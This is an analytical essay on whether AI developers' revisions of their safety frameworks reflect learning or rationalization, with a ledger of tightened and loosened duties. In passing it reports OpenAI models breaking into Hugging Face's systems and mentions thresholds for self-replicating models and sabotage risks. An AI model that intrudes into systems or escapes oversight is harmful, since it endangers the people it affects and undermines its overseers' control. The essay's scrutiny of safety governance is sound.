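# Telling Institutional Learning from Rationalization in AI Developers' Accounts of Their First Safety Frameworks

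## The first safety frameworks and their authors' accounts of running them

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for what it will do if one of its models becomes able to help cause a catastrophe, for example by guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

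All three companies have since changed these policies, and all three attribute the changes at least partly to experience. That explanation may be true, but a company can also drop a rule because it has become burdensome or because a rival is catching up, and then describe the decision as something it learned. Outsiders usually have only the company's written account, which can look almost identical in either case.

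### How an if-then commitment works

The frameworks deal with dangers that did not exist when the developers wrote them. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its RSP, recalled that in September 2023 large language models were "essentially chat interfaces". A company in that position can't say when a dangerous model will arrive, and it has little reason to guard a harmless model as if it were dangerous. So the developers made if-then commitments, promising that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, they would already have certain safeguards in place. The safeguards protect against misuse by customers, theft of the model, or harmful behaviour by the model itself.

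Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which restates the original policy as a set of commitments, gives the clearest account of how the company would act on this kind of threshold.

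In 2024 Anthropic tested any frontier model that had reached four times the computing power of the last one it had tested. It also retested its most capable model every three months, since further training can improve a finished model. Some tests were sets of questions, and others were trials comparing people who had the model with people who had only a search engine. Anthropic undertook to show that a model lacked the dangerous ability being tested or, failing that, to act as if the model had it.

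If the model failed that test, the company had to move to a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic calls these numbered sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its models in 2024 ran under ASL-2, and reaching the threshold required ASL-3. Under ASL-3, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) from theft by criminals and other non-state groups. It also had to protect its products from misuse, largely with classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

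Anthropic wrote that it would "pause training or deployment if necessary", so that it trained, stored and released such models only once it could apply ASL-3. This pause commitment gives the rest of the promise force, because missing its own deadline for safeguards would delay the company's product. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025 as a precaution, while it was still unsure whether they had crossed the threshold.

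OpenAI used a different method to decide when to pause development. OpenAI (2023) graded each model as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards, in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or lower, so it had to stop developing any model that remained critical despite safeguards. One way for a model to be graded critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity, across all software projects, without human help.

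Google DeepMind left itself more room to decide case by case. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) defined its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as the minimum abilities a model would need to play a role in causing severe harm. Tests were to give warning before a model reached a threshold, and the warning would trigger a mitigation plan that weighed "the overall balance of benefits and risks". The post contains no plain promise to pause. However, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts all three companies among eight developers whose policies contain conditions for halting development.

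### Versions and dates

Anthropic keeps a dated list of RSP versions on its website, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page has a similar one. The dates for OpenAI come from the documents themselves, including the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | RSP 1.0 | First version |
| 18 December 2023 | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | First version |
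| 17 May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | First version |
| 15 October 2024 | RSP 2.0 | Six months between rounds of testing instead of three |
| 4 February 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | New measures against deceptive models |
| 15 April 2025 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Two thresholds, High and Critical, replace the four grades |
| 14 May 2025 | RSP 2.2 | Sophisticated insiders fall outside the ASL-3 security standard |
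| 22 September 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | New threshold for harmful manipulation |
| 24 February 2026 | RSP 3.0 | Anthropic's own plans separated from its advice to the industry |
| 17 April 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | New, earlier tier of capability levels |
| 18 August 2026 | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI announces a further revision |

The sources for the last row describe OpenAI's changes to its framework differently. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* added that, according to OpenAI, the framework no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI's own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is milder, promising to "evolve" the framework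 with an approach that builds on the current one and extends beyond it. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new procedures, including a safety review before a model may advance from one stage of development to the next.

### The accounts

A retrospective here means a developer's published account of what it learned from running its framework. Anthropic has published the most. Its *Reflections*, about 3,000 words long, appeared on 20 May 2024, eight months after the first RSP. The text has no named author and is written on behalf of the company throughout. Anthropic released it ahead of the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies, and said it hoped to inform other developers' policies and future efforts by governments.

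Much of Anthropic's post covers practical details. The company reported that question sets are quick to run but may reflect real danger poorly, that trials with human subjects are slow, and that about 8% of its employees were by then working on security or closely related areas. It also conceded that the original policy was ambiguous in places, and warned that overly specific requirements would probably not last where the research was unsettled. But it defended setting test thresholds in advance, even somewhat crude ones, arguing that clear commitments help a company resist pressure to relax its standards.

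The October 2024 account is far shorter, at a little over 400 words. It appears under the heading "Learning from Experience" in a longer update published with RSP 2.0, and is the closest thing to an audit in the set. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed four places where it fell short of the letter of the policy. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which can make a model look safer than it is. The company judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better. It addressed these findings to other AI companies writing their own frameworks.

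Anthropic released RSP 3.0 in February 2026 with an unsigned announcement of about 2,400 words, again in the company's voice but this time for the general public. In it, Anthropic sorted its 2023 hopes for the policy into those that had come true and those that had not. It counted as successes the ASL-3 safeguards and the adoption of broadly similar frameworks by OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months. On the negative side, it said that thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than expected and that governments had moved slowly. It added that one company alone might be unable to put in place the safeguards for still more capable models.

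The Anthropic employee who had led the work on the new version published a personal post the same day, well over twice as long as the announcement. It opens by saying that the views are the author's own, not the company's. The author wrote it for people who already follow the debate over AI risk, and expected some of them to be upset by the retreat from firm commitments. The post is therefore good evidence of how one influential insider saw the change, but much weaker evidence of why the company approved it. It is still unusually useful because the author admits to having pushed for the change for about a year and describes pressures inside the company that the announcement leaves out.

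OpenAI's accounts are less detailed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published with the framework's second version, is an unsigned company post of fewer than 1,000 words for a general audience. In it, OpenAI said it had "learned a great deal" from its own testing, from outside experts and from "lessons from the field". Most of the post describes the new rules, with little on the experience behind them.

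The August 2026 post is about 50% longer and names OpenAI as its author. It responds to recent events more than it reviews the framework's record. OpenAI wrote it weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and days after concluding that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The day it published the post, OpenAI also told reporters some things that the post leaves out. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically.

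Google DeepMind offers very little to examine. The launch post of May 2024, about 1,000 words long, is signed by Dragan, King and Dafoe, but they write as "we" on the company's own site. They could not report experience with the framework, because the company did not expect to have it fully in place until early 2025. They called it "exploratory" and predicted that it would change significantly as the company learned from using it. In its post announcing the third version, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had incorporated lessons from implementing the earlier versions, then described the new rules. The company added a note on version 3.1 to that post in April 2026.

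### Why the accounts need checking

The developers wrote these policies for themselves and can change them. Anthropic calls the RSP a voluntary framework, and both Anthropic and OpenAI describe their policies as living documents. METR found provisions for updating in the policies of twelve developers. Anthropic issued four more versions of the RSP in the four and a half months after version 3.0, most with only small changes. Because these companies had said to expect revisions, a revision alone doesn't reveal a company's motive.

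Safety frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, but companies largely address these duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026), for example, published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices match the law. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires. Those extra practices are the easiest for a company to drop, and when it drops one, its own explanation may be the only one available.

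People outside the companies had reason to take the original promises seriously. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic also wanted others to copy the policy, and says that the principles behind such voluntary standards have helped to shape early laws. Other developers and legislators should copy its later lessons too if those are sound, but they would be weakening a rule for no good reason if the lessons are really excuses.

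These accounts are hard to check because the companies hold most of the evidence. The lapses Anthropic reported in October 2024 came from its own review, and it pointed to an internal report for the details. In 2026 it said that biological tests could no longer settle whether a model was dangerous. It based this mostly on its own results, along with a long laboratory trial that it had supported and whose findings it called ambiguous. OpenAI has not said which lessons came from which tests. Anthropic has taken a step towards opening its records. Under RSP 3.0, it must publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the danger from its models, every three to six months, and in certain circumstances it must let outside experts review the report with few or no redactions. When it announced the rule, it said that its current models did not yet require such a review.

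## What separates learning from rationalization

An institution learns when evidence causes it to change a policy and different evidence would have led to a different change. It rationalizes when it makes a decision on other grounds and then gives reasons for it, whether or not the person giving them knows this. Both definitions depend on what caused the change, so a company can learn something false or rationalize with true reasons.

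Philosophers define rationalization in much the same way. *A Theory of Rationalization* (Schwitzgebel, 2015) proposed four conditions: a person believes something, she tries to justify the belief so that it looks rational, she comes to accept the justification as her grounds, and the real causes of her belief are very different from those grounds.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, give the example of Dana, who buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that the seller is a fool, that he sold her wet papers last week, and that nearly everyone keeps the money when this happens. If she had watched someone else pocket it, she would have thought it plainly wrong. Dana reached her conclusion because she wanted to keep the $20, and for the same reason she accepted weaker arguments than she otherwise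 would have.

They suggest two questions for spotting a case like this. Would Dana have been about as confident without these particular justifications? Would she have found them good enough if she had not wanted the money? A yes to the first or a no to the second points to rationalization.

### One sentence from two firms

Two hypothetical AI developers, Alder and Birch, each promised to stop training any model that reached a certain capability threshold. Both have since dropped the promise, explaining that "thresholds proved more ambiguous than we expected."

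Alder ran its tests four times in eighteen months, and each time its biologists disagreed about whether the model had crossed the threshold. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question. The safety team proposed a different rule, and the board accepted it after reading the results. If the tests had given clear answers, Alder would have kept its promise.

Birch's executives noticed that the promise would delay a product by six months, just as a rival was preparing to release its own. They dropped the promise and asked the policy team for an explanation. The team went through the test results, found them mixed, and wrote the sentence.

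Both firms wrote the same sentence, and it is true at both. They differ in what they would have done had circumstances been different. If the test results had been clear, Alder would have kept its promise, while Birch's policy team would have looked for another explanation for the change, perhaps the cost of testing. If no product had been waiting, Alder would still have changed its rule, while Birch's executives would have seen the mixed results and left the promise alone.

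These imagined changes are good evidence, but Schwitzgebel and Ellis don't make them part of the definition. Even a strongly motivated person may give up a conclusion if she can't find a minimally plausible argument for it. A habitual rationalizer also sometimes finds reasons that would have convinced an impartial judge.

A third firm, Cedar, is harder to classify. Its board found the mixed results persuasive enough to drop the promise, but the product delay alone would have led it to do the same. Under the strict definition, Cedar did not learn, because it would have dropped the promise whatever the evidence showed, even though its board understood the evidence. Real companies are probably closer to Cedar than to Alder or Birch. For them, the sensible question is how much of the change the evidence explains.

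### Lies, motivated reasoning and convenient truths

Whether someone is lying depends on what they believe. A Birch spokesperson who knew nothing about the executives' meeting could publish the sentence honestly. An executive who attended the meeting and gave ambiguity as the reason would be lying about the reason, even though the tests really were ambiguous.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis count a justification as rationalization only if the person accepts it at least weakly and for a time, which excludes deliberate lies. That makes sense for a theory about one person's mind, but in a company one group often makes the decision and another explains it, and an outsider can't tell an executive who knows the real reason from a spokesperson who doesn't. The wider definition covers both, because evidence about thresholds didn't change the policy in either case.

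Motivated reasoning begins earlier, while people are still making up their minds. They look at the evidence sincerely, but what they want affects how much weight they give it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a man who would lean slightly towards a conclusion on the evidence alone, but becomes moderately confident because he likes it. They see no sharp distinction between his case and Dana's.

An experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner, described by Schwitzgebel and Ellis, shows how hard rationalization is to detect. The researchers asked people to assess college applicants and then rank the importance of admissions test scores, school grades and other factors. Participants who had scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to rank test scores above grades when a Black applicant had poor scores and excellent grades, and to do the reverse when a Black applicant had the opposite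 record. Either ranking alone is defensible. The researchers could see the pattern only because they could vary the applicant, and nobody can rerun a company's decision without the commercial pressure.

Evidence still has some influence in motivated reasoning, but people require less of it for conclusions they want than for ones they don't. A firm might drop an expensive rule after four mixed results when it would have demanded forty before adopting one. If learning is defined as change caused by evidence, this firm has learned a little, but less than it claims.

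A true lesson can also save money. If Alder's new rule lets it release a product six months sooner, Alder has still learned, provided the test results would have led it to change the rule without that benefit. Birch is still rationalizing even if its arguments are good. In *What is "Rationalization"?*, Schwitzgebel (2007) observed that a person whose goals in using an argument are wrong is rationalizing, however sound the argument is. Convenience matters because it is a second possible cause of the change, so an outsider has to decide which cause was responsible.

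### How organisations learn

A company has no mind of its own, but according to Argyris and Schon in *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, an organisation can learn when individuals inquire into a problem on its behalf and their conclusions change how it acts and become part of its records, procedures and shared picture of its work. If only one employee holds an insight, the organisation loses it when she leaves. A written safety framework is one place where a company could keep such conclusions after the people who reached them have left.

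Argyris and Schon distinguish two kinds of learning by what an organisation changes. In single-loop learning, it corrects an error by changing its methods but keeps its values, as when engineers alter a production process because inspectors have found defects. In double-loop learning, it also changes the values it uses to judge success. Argyris and Schon borrow an analogy from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, in which a heating system that opens and closes valves to hold a room at a set temperature resembles single-loop learning, and changing the temperature setting resembles double-loop learning.

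When Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, it changed a method but kept the aim of catching dangerous abilities in time. RSP 3.0 went further by separating Anthropic's own plans from its advice to the industry. This changed what Anthropic would hold itself to, which is much closer to changing the aim itself. A claim of learning supports the first kind of change more directly, because the old aim remains as a standard for judging the new method. When the aim changes, Argyris and Schon say, only a specific critique of the new values and of the inquiry behind them can show whether the change is desirable.

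They also describe how a dispute over values can end without learning. In their example, a chemical company sets up a research division to find new products, and the division's inventions would push the company into consumer goods, a business it doesn't understand. Some managers want growth and others want predictable operations. If the chief executive sides with the researchers and overrules the rest, or if neither camp prevails and they compromise, the company has settled the conflict but has not learned from it. It learns if the managers ask why they hold their positions and what the company would give up under each, and then rework their priorities based on the answers.

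The Anthropic employee who led the work on RSP 3.0 reports learning that binding commitments were harder to get right than he had thought. He also says he never saw getting careful companies to slow down alone, while others did not, as part of the model, so he had no lesson to learn on that point. Anthropic may still have learned one if evidence changed the minds of colleagues who had believed in the pause commitment, but the public accounts do not show whether that happened or those colleagues lost an argument.

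### Learning the wrong lesson

An organisation can change a policy in response to evidence and still draw the wrong lesson from it. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) defines such learning as "encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior", and much of the review is about how badly those inferences can go wrong. An organisation usually has only a few observations, many things change at once, and it is often unclear what should have counted as success.

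Superstitious learning occurs when people have a compelling sense of having learned something but have mistaken what caused what. For instance, almost any routine looks like a success in very good times, while in very bad times every routine seems to fail and an organisation may blame whichever one it was using.

*Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* tests the idea on a sample of US bank mergers. The more highly managers rated the success of their earlier acquisitions, the worse their next merger performed. The paper argues that rare and complex decisions are especially prone to this, partly because their outcomes are hard to measure.

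Running a safety framework has some of the same features. Anthropic activated ASL-3 only nine months before it released RSP 3.0, so it had little experience under a stricter level. The catastrophe that the rules exist to prevent has not happened, but its absence does not show whether the rules worked or the models were not yet dangerous enough to cause it. A developer could therefore sincerely draw the wrong lesson. That would still be learning under the causal definition, but proving that the developer was sincere would not give other companies a reason to adopt the lesson.

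People's interests within an organisation bias these readings in predictable ways. Levitt and March report that leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or outside forces, while their internal opponents do the reverse. When a policy fails, its supporters are also more likely than its opponents to conclude that the organisation didn't pursue it hard enough.

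Anthropic's announcement of RSP 3.0 partly fits this description, because it counted the company's own safeguards as a success and attributed the disappointments largely to ambiguous science and slow governments. But the science may have been ambiguous, and governments could have moved faster, so the fit is only weak evidence of rationalization. The company's October 2024 account of its own lapses doesn't fit the description. Critics have their own version of the bias. Someone who always wanted binding commitments will readily believe that thresholds stayed ambiguous because the company didn't work hard enough on its tests.

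Research on government adds a complication, because it uses "learning" to mean several different things. Bennett and Howlett's *The lessons of learning* (1992) sought to reconcile rival notions of learning that had developed to challenge explanations of policy change based on conflict. One useful division is between learning about policy and learning about politics. May's *Policy Learning and Failure* (1992) is a standard reference for the policy side. *Learning in Political Analysis* (2023) cites it for learning about policy instruments, including technical matters and the information needed to put a policy into practice. May's *Fostering Policy Learning* (1999) later divided policy learning into instrumental and social forms, and described its subject as "what is desired and what works".

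Biegelbauer (2016) describes political learning as learning about strategies for reaching a political goal. A developer might weaken its framework after discovering that customers don't mind, or that legislators won't require anything a company finds painful. It would have learned, because evidence changed its policy. If it told the public that the change came from what it had learned about biological testing, it would also be rationalizing. Since one decision can involve both, assessing a retrospective requires establishing whether the evidence it cites is the evidence that changed the rule.

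### Can rationalization be useful?

In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman defends rationalization as a way of acquiring knowledge. Instinct, habit and social norms guide much of what people do without any reasoning on their part, and they often contain good information because natural selection or long experience shaped them. An infant who pulls back from a ledge has no belief about heights. If the infant then adopts the belief that heights are dangerous, which would have made the retreat sensible, it has invented a reason and learned something true. Cushman calls this a useful fiction.

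Something similar could happen in a company where engineers keep granting exceptions to a security rule, mostly out of habit. When somebody asks them why, they work out an explanation after the fact and find that the rule blocks harmless work and stops no thieves. The engineers had been acting on knowledge that nobody had put into words.

Cushman argues, however, that rationalization helps only where the behaviour it explains came from something adaptive. He concedes that if people rationalized only their outright errors, they would spread those errors into their beliefs and desires. His argument also relies on habits and instincts serving the same ultimate purpose as reasoning. Commercial pressure does not meet that condition for safety rules. It is a fairly reliable guide to what will sell, but a company that bases its beliefs about danger on decisions made under that pressure will tend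 to believe whatever lets it go on selling.

Several replies published alongside Cushman's article raise related objections. *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) argues that rationalization introduces errors into the picture of the world that people need for planning. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) argues that rationalization is unlikely to help in many important areas, and that Cushman goes too far in claiming it is mostly right on average. *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020) denies that inventing reasons for a past action is the standard case of rationalization.

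Cushman's review also gives a reason not to put much weight on how sincere a speaker seems. In one experiment he describes, researchers tricked people into thinking they had subliminally chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. Those who believed they had chosen Greece began to like it more. If people come to believe in reasons for choices they never made, executives can surely come to believe in reasons for choices they did make. The experiments concern individuals, so they don't show how often this happens in companies.

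### How much a statement should change one's mind

Since nobody can rerun a company's decision, an outsider has to work from what the company says and does. A piece of evidence helps to the extent that it is more probable under one explanation than under the other, and the likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the company learned, divided by the probability of seeing it if the company is rationalizing. The rule for using it is short:

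odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

An outsider who starts undecided gives learning a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The company says that thresholds proved more ambiguous than it expected. A company that had learned this might say so with a probability of 0.9. A company with something to cover up would probably say it too, because the remark is plausible and easy to make, but it could choose other excuses instead, so its probability is perhaps 0.7. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.3, which raises the outsider's confidence in learning from 50% to 56%.

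Now suppose the company admits that its tests missed a dangerous ability for two months while it was selling the model. Even an honest company might keep quiet about that, so the probability of the admission might be only 0.3 under learning. A company looking for a respectable excuse would hardly ever volunteer it, so the probability might be 0.05 under rationalization. Confidence that the company learned then rises from 50% to 86%. The admission is much less likely than the stock remark under either explanation, but it is stronger evidence because it is six times as likely under learning as under rationalization.

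A missing admission is also evidence, though weaker. With the same numbers, an honest company makes no admission 70% of the time and a rationalizing one 95% of the time, a ratio of about 0.74.

| Confidence in learning beforehand | After the stock remark | After the costly admission | After silence instead of the admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 60% | 16% |
| 50% | 56% | 86% | 42% |
| 80% | 84% | 96% | 75% |

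The admission will greatly reduce, but not end, the disagreement between a sceptic and an admirer of the company, while the stock remark will hardly change either one's view.

The outsider could reach a ratio of 6 by collecting about seven independent remarks with a ratio of 1.3 each. Seven paragraphs from the same communications team are not independent, because once a company has settled on a story, each further sentence is likely to fit it anyway and should hardly count.

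Admissions can also lose their value as evidence if readers start rewarding companies for confessing, because a company with something to hide will learn to confess to small things. If the probability of an admission under rationalization rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1.5. The weight of an admission therefore depends on how much it damages the company. Of the lapses Anthropic reported in 2024, the three-day delay gave critics very little to use, while the incomplete tests were more damaging to admit because they cast doubt on the results.

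The probabilities are judgements, and two careful people may choose different ones. But to write them down, each person has to ask how likely a company that was rationalizing would have been to say the same thing. Readers often skip that question when they find an explanation plausible.

### Should outsiders judge the revision and ignore the motive?

The employee who led the work on RSP 3.0 would prefer that people spent their time differently. He wants outsiders to ask whether a revision is good on its merits, without presuming that a change is bad, or fine, merely because it is a change. He also worries about the effect of suspicion. If every revision brings an accusation of bad faith, people will be afraid to admit mistakes, and companies will keep rules that don't work. Set out in steps, the case against investigating motives looks like this:

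1. A revision is good if it reduces the risk of catastrophe more than the old rule did.
2. Whether it does so depends on facts about models, tests, safeguards, rivals and governments.
3. The company's motive for making the revision changes none of those facts.
4. Outsiders who want to know whether the revision is good should therefore examine the facts and leave the motive alone.

Much of this is right. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, and Birch's case shows why it is a mistake. Its executives dropped their promise in order to protect a product launch, but the thresholds were in fact ambiguous. Showing that a company rationalized removes one reason to believe its lesson, but it is not evidence that the lesson is false. A reader who stops trusting Birch should return to whatever she thought about thresholds before reading its account.

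Schwitzgebel and Ellis hold that rationalization makes people overconfident and gets in the way of criticism and honest discussion. A blogger replying to them in *Rationalization* (2016) finds none of these harms particularly strong. That reply works best where everyone can see the same facts. The blogger has a point about philosophers, who are Schwitzgebel and Ellis's main subject, because a reader can test a philosopher's written argument without knowing what its author wanted to be true.

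A safety framework is different, because outsiders often can't get at the facts they need to examine in step 4. When Anthropic says that its biological tests no longer settle whether a model is dangerous, most readers must decide whether to take its word, and they can reasonably consider its interests in deciding. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine a study by an ice-cream manufacturers' group which finds that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to a person's life. A reader has good grounds to expect a flaw in that study, so it is fair for her to look for one.

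A reader can reasonably be suspicious of a company's account even if everything in it is true. Suppose Birch ran ten tests, of which six gave clear answers and four were mixed. If its policy team wants an excuse, it will report only the four mixed results, and report them accurately. Alder, with the same ten results, would report all of them, because it was trying to find out whether the thresholds worked. A reader who sees four mixed results has to guess what other results the company has, and her best guess depends on why the company was examining them.

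Step 3 is also false for one important kind of fact. A voluntary framework is largely a set of promises, and how much a promise reduces risk depends on whether the company will keep it. The company's motive for its last revision is some of the best evidence of whether it will. If Alder replaced its rule because the tests had failed, its new rule should last until there is evidence against it. Birch's new rule may be better written and better suited to ambiguous tests, but there is little reason to expect Birch to keep it when faced with another six-month delay.

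The employee himself says that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons. "Bad reasons" could mean weak arguments, which outsiders can often look for in the text, or bad motives, which somebody would have to investigate. His complaint is fairest against people who treat the loosening of a rule as proof of bad faith, which Alder's loosening was not. When he and his colleagues offer an argument that anyone can follow, such as the claim that a lone pause would hand the lead to less careful rivals, it deserves an answer on its merits, whoever gains from it. But readers are entitled to ask what the company stood to gain when they can't see the tests whose results it reports.

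## Whether the lessons tighten rules as well as loosen them

Readers who can't see a company's tests can still see whether its rules became stricter or looser. The developers wrote their first frameworks for models that did not exist yet, so they must have made some rules too strict and others too weak. A company that learns without bias should find mistakes of both kinds. If nearly all its lessons are reasons to relax a rule, either its first framework was unusually strict or the company was looking for such reasons.

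### Sorting the changes

The ledger below sorts the main changes by what the company must now do. A duty is tighter if the company has to take a new precaution, or meet a new condition before it trains or releases a model. It is looser if the company no longer has to do something, or has to do it only at a higher level of model capability than before. A change counts as disclosure if the company must record or publish more but can otherwise act as it did. A change is unclear if it replaces one requirement with another and which is stricter depends on how the company applies them.

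Most of the entries for Anthropic come from the changelog in version 3.4 of the RSP, where Anthropic describes each revision since 2023. Anthropic describes version 3.0 there only as a comprehensive rewrite, so the entries for that version come from the text of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison Williams and Freund wrote for the research blog of GovAI, an AI governance institute. The entries for OpenAI come from the second version of its Preparedness Framework.

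| Revision | Tighter duty | Looser duty | More disclosure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0 | Threshold for AI research; internal critics and outside experts comment on assessments | Checkpoint instead of self-replication threshold; six months between full tests; no fixed safety margin; two fewer protections under ASL-2; lighter safeguards for trusted users | Capability and Safeguards Reports | Written case instead of preset tests; outcomes instead of lists of controls; general standard for testing effort |
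| RSP 2.1 | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | | |
| RSP 2.2 | | Fewer insiders to guard against under ASL-3 | | |
| RSP 3.0 | ASL-3 whatever rivals do; board approval for some decisions; effort to match rivals' better safeguards | No pause commitment; RAND Security Level 4 only a recommendation; no lower threshold for AI research; no affirmative case; no radiological or nuclear category | Sabotage category; Risk Reports; Roadmap | |
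| RSP 3.1 | | No separate internal reviewers for Risk Reports | | New wording of AI research threshold |
| RSP 3.2 | | | Outside review at the request of Anthropic's trust | |
| RSP 3.3 | | | | New wording of threshold for novel weapons |
| RSP 3.4 | | Narrower AI research threshold; full Risk Reports for fewer staff; reports up to 30 days behind | Notice of redactions | |
| Preparedness Framework 2 | | No persuasion category; competitor clause | Safeguards Reports | Two levels instead of four; release at High with safeguards; research categories |

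By this count, Anthropic loosened sixteen duties and tightened six, while OpenAI loosened two and tightened none outright. Another reader could split or merge some entries and get different totals, and the entries differ greatly in importance.

### Anthropic's changes in 2024 and 2025

In its *Reflections* of May 2024, Anthropic preferred to outline broadly what safeguards should achieve and attest that it had met those aims, rather than list controls in detail. It applied that preference in version 2.0 of the RSP that October, which set the standard that ASL-3 safeguards had to reach but stopped specifying many of the safeguards themselves. This could be stricter, because a company can implement every listed control and still leave a vulnerability. But a general standard is far harder for an outsider to check than a list, and it leaves much of the judging to the company.

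Version 2.0 also stopped having the board approve particular tests in advance. Instead, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic explained the change by saying that preset tests might miss new dangers or might be more cautious than the threshold required, so its reasons supported both tightening and loosening the rules.

Anthropic's reason for dropping the safety margin is harder to accept. The first RSP had called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, measured in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates, arguing that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. That uncertainty was real, but it could as easily have led to a tighter rule. An engineer who doesn't know how much weight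 a bridge will hold usually allows a larger margin.

The change to the rule about effort in testing could have tightened or loosened it. Version 2.0 replaced the instruction to use 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities with one to match the effort a likely adversary would make. A well-funded adversary might make a greater effort than the old rule demanded. Anthropic had just admitted that some of its tests left out basic techniques, which was a reason for a firmer rule. The new rule is firmer only if the company estimates its adversaries honestly.

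Some of the loosened requirements may well have improved safety. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to spend time running tests that they could have spent improving them, so it extended the interval to six months. It also reconsidered its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. It had chosen that threshold partly as a placeholder while it studied the threat, and it now thought that these abilities did not call for ASL-3. Reaching the threshold would still prompt more testing and faster preparation.

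Anthropic decided that its first policy had been too weak on AI research. Version 2.0 added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development, because progress might then be too fast for the company to test for new dangers. In March 2025, version 2.1 split this threshold in two and added another for models that could substantially help a state with moderate resources build weapons. Both versions are better evidence of unbiased learning than version 2.2, which only narrowed the ASL-3 security standard.

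### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 removed the language that implied Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, and kept a duty to delay only in certain competitive situations. Anthropic explained this as a collective action problem. If it stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen". So the largest loosening in the ledger rests more on a forecast about rivals than on Anthropic's experience of running the policy.

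A second reason for the change comes more from experience. As Williams and Freund describe it, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would bring expensive safeguards or even a pause. A company would find this awkward to admit, and could learn it only by working under the rule, or at least by thinking hard about how its staff would behave under it.

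Anthropic also loosened its security commitments. RAND, an American research organisation, has a scale for the security of model weights, on which Level 4 is meant to stop theft by states. Earlier versions of the RSP had an equivalent in their ASL-4 security standard. Version 3.0 includes Level 4 only among its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

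Version 3.0 raised the threshold for AI research by dropping the lower of two. The lower threshold covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Reaching it required the company to develop an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The remaining threshold is similar to the old higher one and covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Williams and Freund point out that Version 3.0 also dropped the commitment to an affirmative case. It keeps a "strong argument" for safety only as a recommendation to the industry, though Risk Reports may include some of the analysis.

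Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic now thinks these risks are unlikely to lead to catastrophe. That guess may be right, but without a stated reason, outsiders have no lesson to assess.

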